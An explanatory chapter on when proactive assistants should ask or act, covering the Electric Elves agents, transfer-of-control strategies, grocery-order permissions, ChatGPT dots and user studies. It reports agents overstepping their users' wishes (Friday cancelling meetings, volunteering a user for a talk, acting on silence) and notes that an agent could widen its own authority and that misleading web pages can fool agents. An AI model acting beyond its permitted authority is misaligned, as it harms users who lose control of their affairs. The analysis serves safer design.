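Each question is a greater burden when the assistant asks many. The 0.15 may be fair for one question a week, but an assistant that also handles her meetings, heating and invoices might ask ten times a day. Each question could pass the test by itself, yet together they could drive her to switch the assistant off. Once the figure exceeds 0.34, asking about the groceries is not the best choice, whatever the probability. Frequent questions may also bring on *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes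 with answering many approval requests. If she taps "yes" without reading, the assistant has interrupted her only to place the same order it would have placed without asking.

One remedy is to limit the number of questions and use them where they help most. Another is to make each question less of a burden on the user, which also raises the confidence the assistant needs to act without asking. Reducing that burden to 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.94, so at 0.92 the assistant should ask even though the shop gives refunds.

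*Jarvis* (2026) gives some evidence that it matters how an assistant asks. Its speech agent for group meetings spoke up directly in one part of the study, and in the next it raised a hand and waited for permission. The average rating (higher is better) rose from 3.57 to 4.70 for "not intrusive" and from 3.83 to 4.57 for "did not interrupt others". The hand-raising part always came second, so the ratings may have risen because participants had got used to the agent. However, participants also preferred hand-raising when they had to choose.

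### What studies of asking and acting have found

In a Samsung-funded experiment in 2024, six people each spent about two and a half hours in a furnished studio flat with what they believed was a voice assistant. In each session, a design student in a control room played the assistant, watching through cameras, typing its words and controlling the lights, blinds, television and music. The students started a conversation about 30 times per session on average, or once every five minutes. None of the users reported being annoyed.

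The students could have operated the devices themselves, but they always asked first. The users all wanted to be asked, even when the suggestion was right. One man was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He was pleased with the offer, but said afterwards that he would not have wanted the volume lowered without his permission.

Horvitz assumes that a user typically values a wanted act more if it happens without a question, but these six people seem to have felt the opposite. For someone like that, there is no action threshold. Suppose the shopper dislikes having the decision made for her, so an order placed without asking is worth only 0.8 to her even when she wants it. Asking would then be better than ordering at every probability, including 100%, and improving the routine model would not change that.

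The experiment is weak evidence that most people feel this way about most acts. The researchers had told the students to respect the users' agency, so the students could be expected to ask. No user tried an assistant that acted without being asked, and none had to answer questions for a second week. The shopper might well welcome a question on her first Thursday but be tired of it by her fortieth. The right volume for music also changes from minute to minute, unlike a weekly basket.

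Preferences also differ by task and by person. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about what a household robot should do. Each considered 74 to 85 tasks, and the interviews covered 173 different tasks. For each task, the person chose whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it or leave it alone. Agreement between people was low, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. One person was happy for the robot to mix cake batter, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves.

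Patel and Chernova then trained a system to predict each person's choice for new tasks. After 40 examples from a person, the system was right 71% of the time, which was 16% better than GPT-4, then a leading language model, and 54% better than a system of explicit rules. They also sorted the mistakes by their effect. The robot might perform a task the user had meant to prohibit, skip one the user was counting on, perform one at the wrong time or give a needless reminder.

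Those categories correspond closely to the cells of the shopper's table. Doing a prohibited task is like placing an unwanted order, and skipping a task is like doing nothing when she wanted the groceries. The trained system made the first mistake on 9% of tasks and the second more often. Most mistakes by GPT-4 and the rule-based system were prohibited tasks. The rule-based system made most of its worst errors because it did the task whenever no rule applied. Two equally accurate systems can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do, so a designer should count each kind of mistake separately and then weight it by the harm it causes.

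Collecting such preferences from real users is slow, so Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated users in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. A language model, GPT-4.1, played 1,000 invented people, each over a week of activities, and reacted to an assistant's offers. This produced about 100,000 examples for training a language model small enough to run on a phone. The researchers tested timing by measuring how often the assistant's choice to step in or keep quiet matched what the simulated user would accept. The untrained model scored 0.140. Training on good replies alone raised the score to 0.393, and also teaching the model which kinds of preference were at stake, such as timing or how much control the user keeps, raised it to 0.817.

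The improvement depends heavily on which model simulates the user. In a separate comparison, the trained assistant scored 0.875 with GPT-4.1 as the user, 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama 3.1. Tossing a coin at each moment would score about 0.5. Much of what the assistant learned may therefore be specific to how GPT-4.1 simulates people, so designers should test thresholds from such a simulation on real users before adopting them.

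Xuan and colleagues also ran tests with 34 people, who preferred the trained assistant's reply to an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons. They judged replies written for invented characters, so the result suggests that the replies were better in general more than that they suited each participant better. In a second test, an assistant that adapted to feedback got higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction than one that did not. The researchers treat that result as descriptive because the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

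None of these experiments measured the cost of an interruption in units that a designer could put into the formula. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants, organises the field around the same comparison of expected benefit and cost. An finds two bodies of work that hardly cite each other. Research from 1999 to 2017 defined the cost of interruption rigorously but had no software that could do much with it. The agents of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but their designers measure the cost "only in fragments". Some count false alarms, while others count mental effort, breaches of social convention or computing time, and no work combines these measures.

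According to the survey, part of the problem is measurement. Developers of health apps can send a prompt at random moments and check whether it improves an outcome that researchers have already validated. Developers of assistants for everyday life have no agreed equivalent to train against. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), who study assistants that guide people through a task step by step, also report important gaps in what current models can do and call for tests that take timing into account.

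A grocery service could use the health researchers' method on a small scale. With the shopper's consent, the assistant could choose at random between ordering and asking in weeks when the probability is close to the action threshold. After several months, her cancellations, returns and ratings would show which she prefers.

### Who sets the values

The outcome depends on the utilities as much as on the prediction, but the rule takes the utilities as given. In practice, the company that makes the assistant chooses the default utilities, and it may earn a commission on every order. Suppose the company adds 0.1 to the value of ordering, whether or not the shopper wants the groceries. The action threshold then drops from 0.81 to 0.69. In the case without refunds, it drops from 0.95 to 0.91, so at a predicted probability of 0.92 the assistant buys a basket it should have asked about.

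A calibration check would not reveal this bias, because the prediction is still correct. It may not even appear as a number in the code. *PRISM* criticises the common practice of tuning prompts to win acceptance and only later adding rules of thumb for when to speak. This makes it hard to separate what the software has learned from how the company wants the product to behave.

The company has reasons to hold back. Xuan and colleagues note that repeated bad experiences can lead people to ignore suggestions or turn off proactive features, and unwanted groceries also lead to returns and complaints. But these pressures apply only to mistakes that users notice, and the company loses nothing when a shopper keeps groceries she did not really want because returning them is a nuisance.

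An outside auditor can test for such a bias if the company logs each probability and decision. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly has implicitly assumed some set of utilities. The auditor can find the probability at which the assistant switches from asking to ordering, then work out the ratio of harm to benefit that it implies. A threshold of 0.81 implies that, compared with asking, ordering unasked does about 4.3 times as much harm when she does not want the groceries as it does good when she does. At 0.69 the figure is only 2.2, and the company would have to explain why it gives unwanted orders about half the weight that its customer does.

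One reply to the objection is that users can set the values themselves, as LookOut allowed. Few people could say whether a question is worth 0.85 or 0.75 to them, but they can say how many wanted orders they would be willing to confirm to avoid receiving an unwanted one, which gives the same ratio. An answer of four gives a threshold of 0.80, and an answer of 19 gives 0.95. On the shopper's record, asking every week requires 11.5 confirmations of wanted orders for each exception it catches. The assistant should ask if her own number is higher than 11.5 and order if it is lower.

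There is much less evidence that people use such settings. Horvitz describes LookOut's controls but does not say how many users changed them. Patel and Chernova calculated that their participants would need an average of 76.5 explicit rules for every 100 situations to express their preferences exactly. That figure concerns a robot that might do any household task. A grocery order needs far fewer choices, and a limit such as "always ask above £50" can apply regardless of the calculation's result.

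People seem more willing to explain themselves in conversation. In the studio flat experiment, four of the six users began giving reasons when they rejected a suggestion, because they noticed that the assistant remembered what they told it. One refused Korean songs while she was reading and explained that the lyrics distracted her. An assistant could collect the shopper's number in the same way, by asking after an unwanted order whether she would like it to check with her more often. Such remarks can still change only the settings that the company has made adjustable. Two and a half hours in a laboratory flat also cannot show whether people would keep giving reasons for months. The defaults therefore have to be fair to a user who never changes them, which means leaving the company's commission out of the utilities and asking first where an unwanted act would be hard to undo.

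## Planning for a user who does not answer

Horvitz's thresholds determine when an assistant should ask, on the assumption that the user will answer promptly. Suppose the assistant asks the shopper about her groceries at noon, and the supermarket stops taking orders at six. She may be on a plane, or her phone may be at the bottom of a bag. If she hasn't answered by six, the assistant either places the order or misses the deadline, without her having chosen either. The designer has to decide beforehand which it does.

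Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they let a system of software agents called Electric Elves take over part of their own office routine. The first version made some embarrassing mistakes, and the team published an account of them and of the redesign that followed.

### The first Electric Elves

*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes a system of about 15 agents that ran day and night from June 2000. Nine of them were personal agents, each called Friday and assigned to one person. Friday tracked its user's whereabouts through a calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a satellite receiver outside it. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday could ask what to do, delay or cancel the meeting, or tell the others to start without the user. It also put its user forward to speak at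 research meetings and ordered lunch by fax.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday decided when to act alone. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether they would want it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard program turned the answers into two decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should ask first.

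When the second tree's output was to ask the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, and colleagues who had arrived for meetings were left waiting too. The team therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday followed the first tree's recommendation. The limit helped, but once the system was running around the clock, it led to four failures that the team called dramatic.

Milind Tambe's software assistant, Friday, cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. Its decision tree had overgeneralised from its examples, which any learning system may do. The design fault was that Friday did not factor in how serious a mistake would be, so it could cancel on the director as readily as on anyone else.

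Friday, David Pynadath's software assistant, cancelled his group's weekly research meeting when he didn't answer within five minutes. Friday had passed the decision to him because he was the one who should make it, and his silence had not made its own guess any better. Its design gave it no less disruptive way to gain time, such as a short delay.

Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. Each time, it correctly applied a rule it had learned. But it made each decision separately, without looking ahead or considering the nuisance to everyone else, so it never compared 50 short delays with a single long one.

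Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. The tree had over-generalised again, and Friday had again asked him first, then acted when he did not reply in time. Here the fault was using one time limit for every kind of question. Scerri and colleagues estimate that people took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If a reply is equally likely at any moment, as the team's model assumes, 63% of office replies arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from a handheld. For a talk the figure is less than one in 500, so Tambe was very unlikely to answer Friday in time.

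### Strategies for handing over a decision and taking it back

The redesign replaced the single question and time limit with what Scerri and colleagues call a *transfer-of-control strategy*. This is a planned sequence of steps that hand a decision from the assistant to the user or back, and it can include steps that buy time. The team writes H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for a delay. The old rule, H(5)A, was to ask, wait five minutes, then decide. Under HDHA, the assistant would ask, postpone the meeting, wait for the user again, and decide only if there was still no answer.

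To compare strategies, the designer needs to estimate the following quantities. The quality of a decision, written *Q<sub>H</sub>(t)* for the human and *Q<sub>A</sub>(t)* for the agent, is the expected utility of what each would decide at time *t*. Frequent mistakes lower it, especially if they are harmful. *F(t)* is the probability that the user has replied by time *t*, and *f(t)* is the rate at which that probability grows. *W(t)* is the harm from having no decision until time *t*. It never falls, and it stops rising at the deadline, when waiting longer can do no more harm.

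For a strategy that asks the user and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected utility is

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt + [1 - F(T)]\,[Q_A(T) - W(T)]$$

The integral covers every moment at which she might reply before *T*. For each moment, it subtracts the penalty for waiting from the quality of her decision and weights the result by the chance that she replies then. The rest of the formula covers the case in which she stays silent and the agent decides. A delay adds a fixed penalty but sets *W* back to an earlier time. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next minute of silence adds only the penalty it would have added 15 minutes earlier.

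| Strategy | What the agent does | When it tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decides at once | Its decision is about as good as the user's, or she is unlikely to reply in time |
| H | Asks and waits indefinitely | She decides much better, and the cost of waiting is low or rises steadily |
| HA | Asks, then decides if she is silent | Further waiting would at some point cost more than her better decision is worth |
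| HDA or HDHA | Asks, buys time, then decides if she is still silent | Waiting soon becomes expensive, a delay is cheap, and she has a fair chance of replying |

Waiting indefinitely for a reply can be the best choice. If the user is equally likely to reply at any moment and the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate, the agent faces the same choice after ten minutes of silence as it did when it asked, so if it was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting. A time limit is justified only if something changes, such as a deadline approaching or the harm growing faster. The user's silence can also justify a limit if it suggests that she is away, but a model with a constant chance of reply leaves that out.

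Buying time helps most when the user has a moderate chance of replying. If she is about to answer anyway, the delay gains little, and if she is unreachable, it does harm without getting an answer. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of delays is best in every situation. They tested randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the harm from waiting rose quickly, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance to decide and then act.

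### How the redesigned Elves performed

The team put these estimates into a Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choice that Dey and colleagues also used for routines. For each meeting, it covered about 2,800 possible states, which combined facts such as the time, the user's location and any reply. The software calculated the best action for every state beforehand, so Friday could change course as soon as the user moved or answered. In one resulting policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, Friday asks what to do if the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting. At the starting time it keeps waiting, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes. Each further delay carried a larger penalty, and the design in effect ruled out a fourth.

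The calculated values show why one rule could not suit every meeting. For a small meeting in which the user was active and in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking before deciding scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting in which the user was passive and away from the department, asking before deciding and deciding alone both scored 14.6. These scores depend on costs the researchers chose, so they explain the design more than they test it.

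The agents' performance in use is a better test. Scerri and colleagues report that after the change the agents never repeated any of the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Chalupsky and colleagues count 1,128 monitored meetings. Of the 285 that were rescheduled, the agents rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Scerri and colleagues give a total of nearly 700 meetings for the seven months to December 2000, perhaps because they counted a meeting with several attendees only once. In both papers, people stepped in regularly. The agents settled six of the eight auctions to choose a speaker, and people settled the other two because of special circumstances such as a visitor.

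This is good evidence that the worst faults had gone, but it comes from about ten users in the group that built the system, who judged the results themselves and had no comparison group. The model also treated every reply as correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether someone will be at a meeting, but a tired shopper who taps "yes" may be wrong about what is in her fridge.

In the speaker auctions, the costs and the pattern of replies hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the team replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for bids and then decided. On the records of three past auctions, which ran for days, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other. A simpler assistant that places a weekly grocery order has a task at least as regular, so its designer may need to do the calculation only once, to choose a rule for each kind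 of week.

### What the redesign did not fix

Friday could still only roughly estimate what its user was doing. It used location to predict whether someone would attend a meeting, but a person on the far side of the campus might be hurrying over or might have forgotten. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent treated them as late and moved the meeting. They were adapting to the software's guesses, although a personal assistant is supposed to adapt to its user. Users also felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page.

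Another weakness was that Friday's behaviour could change without warning. It learned some of its probabilities from experience, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time. When Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in their model, they found ranges in which a small change made Friday act very differently. Their own settings lay in more stable ranges. With less stable settings, an agent that had always asked the user could start acting alone after a slight update, and the user would find out only after it had acted.

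Friday asked less often when it expected a slower reply, and it stopped asking altogether when the expected delay was long enough. This is because the formula gives a question little value if the answer will come too late. A user who replied slowly for a month could therefore lose the chance to reply at all, even if she was slow only because she was ill or travelling.

Users wanted to be sure that Friday would leave certain decisions to them. They often knew things about themselves that the designers did not, but few could have expressed that knowledge as probabilities and rewards. The team therefore let them add constraints that took priority over expected utility. Some users forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime. A user who always answered when in the office could require Friday to ask before acting whenever they were there. The software also ruled out any step that might later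 leave Friday with no permitted action.

Scerri and colleagues proved that Friday would obey every such prohibition whenever its model contained a way to do so. The proof covers only the model. If a sensor wrongly places the user outside the office, Friday will not apply a rule for when she is in the office. The team combined all its users' constraints into a set of ten, which removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. No single user supplied that many constraints, so the calculation still determined most of Friday's choices. Current products let users set similar limits.

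### The Thursday order at six o'clock

In the case without refunds, an unwanted order is worth −2 to the shopper, and the assistant asks her every week. If it asks at noon and she has not replied by six, it can place the order, let it lapse, or pay a small fee to hold the delivery slot until ten, without buying anything, and ask her again. If she still has not replied at ten, it must order or release the slot.

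A wanted order is worth 1.0, as before. Letting the order lapse is worth 0.1 if she wanted it, because by then she cannot place it herself, and 0.9 if she did not. Asking her a question subtracts 0.15 if she answers it and nothing if she never sees it. The fee subtracts 0.05. She has an even chance of replying between six and ten.

| At six o'clock | If she wants the order | If she does not | Ordinary week, 98% | Ordinary week, low estimate of 88% | Holiday week, 40% |
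|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the order | 1.0 | −2 | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| Let it lapse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Hold the slot; order at ten if she is silent | 0.875 | −0.675 | 0.84 | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| Hold the slot; release it at ten if she is silent | 0.425 | 0.775 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

In an ordinary week, the assistant should place the order at six if it trusts the 98%. If the true figure is nearer 88%, holding the slot first is slightly better. In a holiday week, ordering at six is by far the worst choice, and the best is to hold the slot and release it if she stays silent. Holding is worth the fee that week only if the chance of a reply by ten is above about 24%. Otherwise the assistant should let the order lapse at six.

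While the assistant can still expect an answer, it needs a probability of 0.95 to order without asking. Once the question has gone unanswered and the only choices left are to order or let the order lapse, 0.76 is enough. The lower threshold is correct for these values, but the same reasoning led Friday to volunteer Tambe for a talk. Because the threshold drops when the user doesn't answer, any error in the prediction or the values does more damage at that point than it would have earlier.

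Silence can also change the prediction. Suppose that on holiday the shopper answers by six 80% of the time when she wants the groceries, but only 50% of the time when she does not, because in those weeks she is often away. Of 100 such Thursdays, she would want the order on 40 and be silent on eight of those. On the other 60 she would not want it, and she would be silent on 30 of those. After a silence, the probability that she wants the order is therefore 8 in 38, or 21%, and letting it lapse becomes the best choice. The formula can account for this because it allows the quality of the agent's decision to vary with time, but the designer has to include the effect.

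### Choosing what silence means

Approval and a veto differ in what the assistant does when the shopper doesn't answer, though the question on their phone could look almost the same in both cases.

Acting on silence makes most sense when the prediction is strong, the act is easy to undo, and waiting harms someone. Most good strategies for the Elves ended with the agent deciding, because colleagues were waiting in a meeting room. Heating a house before its owner gets home is similar, since a wrong guess wastes a little fuel and she can turn the heating off. An assistant might place the grocery order because the user nearly always wants it in ordinary weeks and would otherwise have no food. But the software then counts every silence as a "yes", even from someone who has lost her phone.

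When the user does not answer, it is safer for the assistant to let the matter lapse if acting would spend money she cannot recover or make a promise in her name. A missed message should not commit her to giving a talk, and an invoice can usually wait until morning. But a lapse also harms other people who depend on the decision, and a user who is often busy will keep losing things she wanted.

Postponing a decision makes sense when she will probably reply soon and waiting does little harm. The designer needs to limit the number of delays and still has to choose what happens after the last one. Scerri and colleagues' strategies also let the assistant pass a decision to another person. The shopper's partner could answer for her about the groceries, provided she has agreed beforehand.

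The message at noon should state the default, whatever it is, and when it will take effect. The assistant should also check whether she has opened the message, which Friday often could not tell. If she read at one o'clock that the order would go through at six, her silence is some evidence that she is content. If her phone has been off since breakfast, her silence suggests only that she has not seen the question, and the assistant should choose whichever outcome she can more easily put right the next day.

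## Setting what the assistant may do without asking

The noon message gives the shopper a chance to stop an order, but she may never have agreed to let the assistant spend her money. With a *standing permission*, the user approves a class of acts in advance, and the approval holds until she withdraws it. Some users of Electric Elves set limits of this kind when they forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime.

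### Why the calculation is not enough

A separate permission is useful even under Horvitz's rule, by which the assistant acts only when acting is the best choice for the user. The assistant applies the rule using numbers that may be wrong, and it may have no way of noticing. Suppose a software fault makes it read two bottles of milk as twenty when it copies the shopper's last order. The model still gives a 98% chance that she wants the usual basket, so the assistant places the order, and the bill rises from £42 to about £70. A limit of £50 an order would have stopped the purchase, even though nobody had foreseen the fault.

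The limit works because it depends only on the checkout total, which a few lines of code can compare with £50, and not on the probability or the utilities. A condition such as "only in ordinary weeks" protects her less, because the assistant has to infer from her calendar whether she is on holiday and may be wrong. The most important limits should therefore depend on facts that simple software can check, such as the price, the shop, the day and the delivery address.

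A limit can also make the assistant ask when ordering would be better, such as when prices rise and the correct basket comes to £53. With the values from the refund case, ordering in an ordinary week is worth 0.98 to her and asking is worth 0.85, so she loses 0.13 each time this happens. If it happens every week, she should raise the limit.

The other reason for having the user set the permission is that she then knows what she has allowed and can take it back. This reason would remain even if every number were right. A designer could include in the utilities how much the user dislikes acts she did not approve, but that figure would still be the assistant's estimate of what she would allow. An assistant that relied on this estimate could extend its own authority by revising it. It might go from ordering the usual basket to ordering wine for her guests, and she would find out from the receipt.

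The permission limits what the assistant may do, and the assistant uses the calculation to choose within that limit. An assistant with permission to order on Thursdays need not order in a week when the user's calendar shows dinner out every night.

### What a permission has to specify

A permission such as "handle my groceries" leaves almost everything unspecified. The user also has to decide what the assistant may observe, which actions it may take, how much it may spend, whom it may deal with, how long the permission lasts and how she can withdraw it.

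What the assistant may observe needs its own limits, because the calendar that shows a holiday also shows a hospital appointment. Small steps need permission too. Paying a fee to hold a delivery slot spends money even though it buys no groceries, and accepting a substitute for a sold-out item changes what the user gets. A limit on each order is not enough by itself, because ten orders of £49 would each comply with a £50 limit but total £490. In other routines, the recipient matters more than the amount. Sending the usual invoice to a client of ten years carries much less risk than sending one to a company the user has never billed.

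A permission for the Thursday order, in a shop that gives refunds, might read as follows.

| Term | The shopper's instructions to the assistant |
|---|---|
| What to observe | Read my past orders at this supermarket and the all-day entries in my calendar. Do not read my mail, messages or bank account. |
| Ordinary weeks | Tell me at noon on Thursday what you plan to buy. If I have not ordered or stopped you by six, buy my usual basket and send me the receipt. Leave out anything that is sold out. |
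| Holiday weeks | Ask me at noon. If I have not replied by six, pay up to £2 to hold the slot until ten. If I still have not replied, release it. |
| Amount | Spend no more than £50 on an order, including delivery, and place no more than one order a week. |
| Whom to deal with | Use only this supermarket and the card I have saved there. Deliver only to my home. Send messages only to me. |
| Duration | Stop after thirteen Thursdays unless I renew this. |
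| Early end | Stop if I cancel or return two orders. |
| Withdrawal | If I reply "stop" to any message, cancel whatever the shop can still cancel, give up your access to my account and calendar, and delete what you copied from them. |
| Anything else | Ask me. My silence never widens this permission. |

The limit and the duration together cap what she could lose. If the assistant bought the wrong things every week and she never looked, thirteen orders would cost her at most £650. Without an end date, the total could keep growing. When she sets the end date, she in effect withdraws her permission in advance, while she is thinking about the matter.

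The rule about two cancelled orders also tests the model. Even if the 98% rate is right, there is a 23% chance of at least one unwanted order over thirteen ordinary weeks, so one cancellation is no reason to end the arrangement. Two or more unwanted orders would occur in only about 3% of such periods if the rate is 98%, but in about 47% if it is 88%, the low end of the plausible range. The test works only if she notices the orders she does not want.

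No list covers everything, so the last line matters most when something new happens. If the shop stops selling her soup and offers a larger basket at a discount, an assistant without that line would have to predict again what she wants. With the line, it will ask some needless questions in the first few weeks, and her answers can become new terms.

### How current assistants divide authority

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own.

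When a dot acts without being asked, it is in a mode OpenAI calls proactive research. According to Search Engine Journal, which quotes OpenAI's help pages, a dot in this mode can look through the connected sources its user has permitted and save private notes. The tools it uses for this cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer. Users can give a dot more or less freedom through settings called Custom Rules, but they cannot lift these limits.

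A dot has more freedom in work that its user has assigned, such as checking her calendar every morning or watching a website for changes. For such work, it can operate a browser and its cloud computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists general rules for taking action, the user's Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. A separate check is useful in principle because a misleading email or web page can fool the agent doing the work, making it a poor judge of its own next step.

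Purchases are the most tightly controlled. On 13 November, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with her face, a fingerprint or a similar check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) confirms that every purchase requires such a check. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real one.

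| Kind of work | What a dot may do | Whether the user can loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive research | Read permitted sources and save private notes | No |
| Assigned work | Use connected apps, a browser and a cloud computer, subject to OpenAI's rules and checks | Partly, through Custom Rules |
| Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet | Prepare the purchase and complete it once she approves | Not yet |

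The shopper's sample permission would not work here, because she would have to approve the basket every Thursday. This approval step is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It protects her from the fault with the milk if she reads the total, but she has to be available before the slot closes. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse also asks for a security check before a purchase. Both companies therefore still involve a person when their assistants spend money.

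The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users in future to approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, a category or a period. Those three settings cover only part of the sample permission. A user with a £50 grocery limit for December would still need to choose the shop and the delivery address, and to know how to stop an order already under way. Engadget reports that OpenAI takes no share of purchases so far but expects to eventually. A commission would give the company a reason to encourage broad permissions.

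Custom Rules can be ambiguous even when the user writes them herself. "£50 a week for groceries" could mean that the assistant may spend £50, or that it must warn her once she has spent that much. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, published on 4 December as dots were reaching OpenAI's Plus subscribers, advises users to say that a budget is not authorisation to buy. Its writer, Amanda Caswell, would let an assistant look for a better internet deal but not sign her up with a new provider. Both actions serve the same goal, so a permission that names only the goal does not distinguish between them.

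Dots are weaker at letting users withdraw access. Search Engine Journal reports that disconnecting an app stops new access but does not erase what the dot has already saved from it. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, and resetting the dot also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. A shopper who regretted sharing her calendar could therefore erase what the dot had saved only by losing the Thursday task too. Plugin permissions also apply across dots and OpenAI's ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so a permission she gives for one task may apply more widely than she expects.

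Limits on recipients are easier to enforce. When OpenAI began letting dots text their users on 28 October, it allowed each dot to exchange texts only with its own user. A dot that misjudges what is worth a message can annoy its user, but it cannot embarrass her by texting a client.

### Letting an assistant watch without letting it act

During proactive research, a dot is allowed to see a great deal but do very little. Many interfaces do not offer that combination because they have a single setting for how proactive the assistant is. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, studied what people choose when they can set what an assistant may perceive separately from how far it may take part.

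Their prototype, SpotMe, was a browser extension that helped people explore a public website of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. It could monitor the user's screen, her speech, and her mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, a language model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the previous 30 seconds and chose whether to stay silent, offer help, or help directly. The user could switch off any of the three sources of information. She could also set the furthest step SpotMe could take and switch off particular kinds of help, such as interpreting the data.

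The kinds of help came from an earlier study with 14 people, in which a hidden researcher played the assistant. The researcher stepped in unprompted 70 times, and participants accepted the help 38 times. Khan and colleagues sorted those 38 cases into eight kinds of help. They used the other 32 mainly to learn when an assistant should ask or hold back, since the unwelcome help was often useful in kind but badly timed.

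SpotMe enforced the user's settings in software instead of relying on the language model alone. Before the data reached the model, the software removed any source the user had switched off. After the model made a decision, the software blocked any step beyond the user's limit. A grocery assistant could enforce the £50 limit in the same way, by checking the model's proposed order before payment.

Sixteen people took part in the main study, each in a Zoom session of about 90 minutes. They first used SpotMe, then read a log of when it had stepped in or held back and why, and finally chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven allowed direct help, four allowed SpotMe only to ask, and two wanted it to stay silent. The other three said their choice would depend on the situation. Nine people left all three sources on, but four of them still limited SpotMe to asking or staying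 silent. One of these four wanted it to keep following her work so that she would not have to explain everything when she asked for help.

People who chose "ask" mostly wanted to finish their own thoughts first. One person who allowed direct help thought that answering an offer each time would become tedious, and preferred to ignore help he did not need. These reasons only partly fit the grocery order, because the shopper has to return groceries she doesn't want, whereas she could simply ignore a suggestion about a chart.

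The log helped people understand why SpotMe had not helped. Three participants at first wondered whether it was slow or waiting for a question, then learned from the log that it had considered helping and decided against it. Another switched from direct help to asking, partly because she could check later what it had held back. Some still disagreed with its decisions after reading the reasons, and reading the log did not by itself change the settings. For the shopper, a similar log could list each Thursday the assistant did not order and the reason.

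The study shows that some people want an assistant to watch closely and do little, but it does not show how many. SpotMe began every session with all sources on and direct help allowed, so keeping those settings took no action. It also ran on a researcher's computer, where it could not see anyone's mail or bank balance. People may allow less access at home. Khan and colleagues say that the choices, made after one session, do not measure stable preferences.

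Even in this setting, some participants wanted finer control than an on-off switch. One wanted SpotMe to disregard her conversation if her husband came into the room to discuss something personal. Another thought restricting access would be tiring, because she expected to have to click and scroll more deliberately if SpotMe could not hear her. A shopper who refuses calendar access will likewise have to tell the assistant about her holidays or put up with its questions.

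### Permissions that remove the override

A user can also give up the override itself, sometimes without realising it. On 30 August 2022, a hot day in Colorado, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers could not change their own smart thermostats. They had joined AC Rewards, a programme that paid them $100 to enrol and $25 a year to let the utility reduce their air conditioning when demand was high. KMGH, a Denver television station, reported in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* (2022) that the lockout lasted for hours. Some customers complained of indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

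Customers could normally override the adjustments. Xcel said this was the first time in the programme's six years that they could not, and blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It also pointed out that customers had chosen to take part in return for the payments.

There is a reasonable case for such a lockout. If too many people override the adjustment during a shortage, the saving disappears, and the utility may have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, including homes that never joined. One household's override can therefore harm others, unlike a change to a grocery order. A utility that needs a firm commitment can fairly offer to pay for one.

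The customers' agreement is weaker evidence of consent than Xcel suggested. Whatever the terms said, customers had learned from six years of working overrides that they could always change the temperature. Accepting $25 a year for adjustments they could cancel does not show that they would have accepted the same sum without that option. A designer who needs a lockout should ask and pay for it separately. The permission should state the longest duration and the highest indoor temperature, and exempt anyone whose health depends on cooling.

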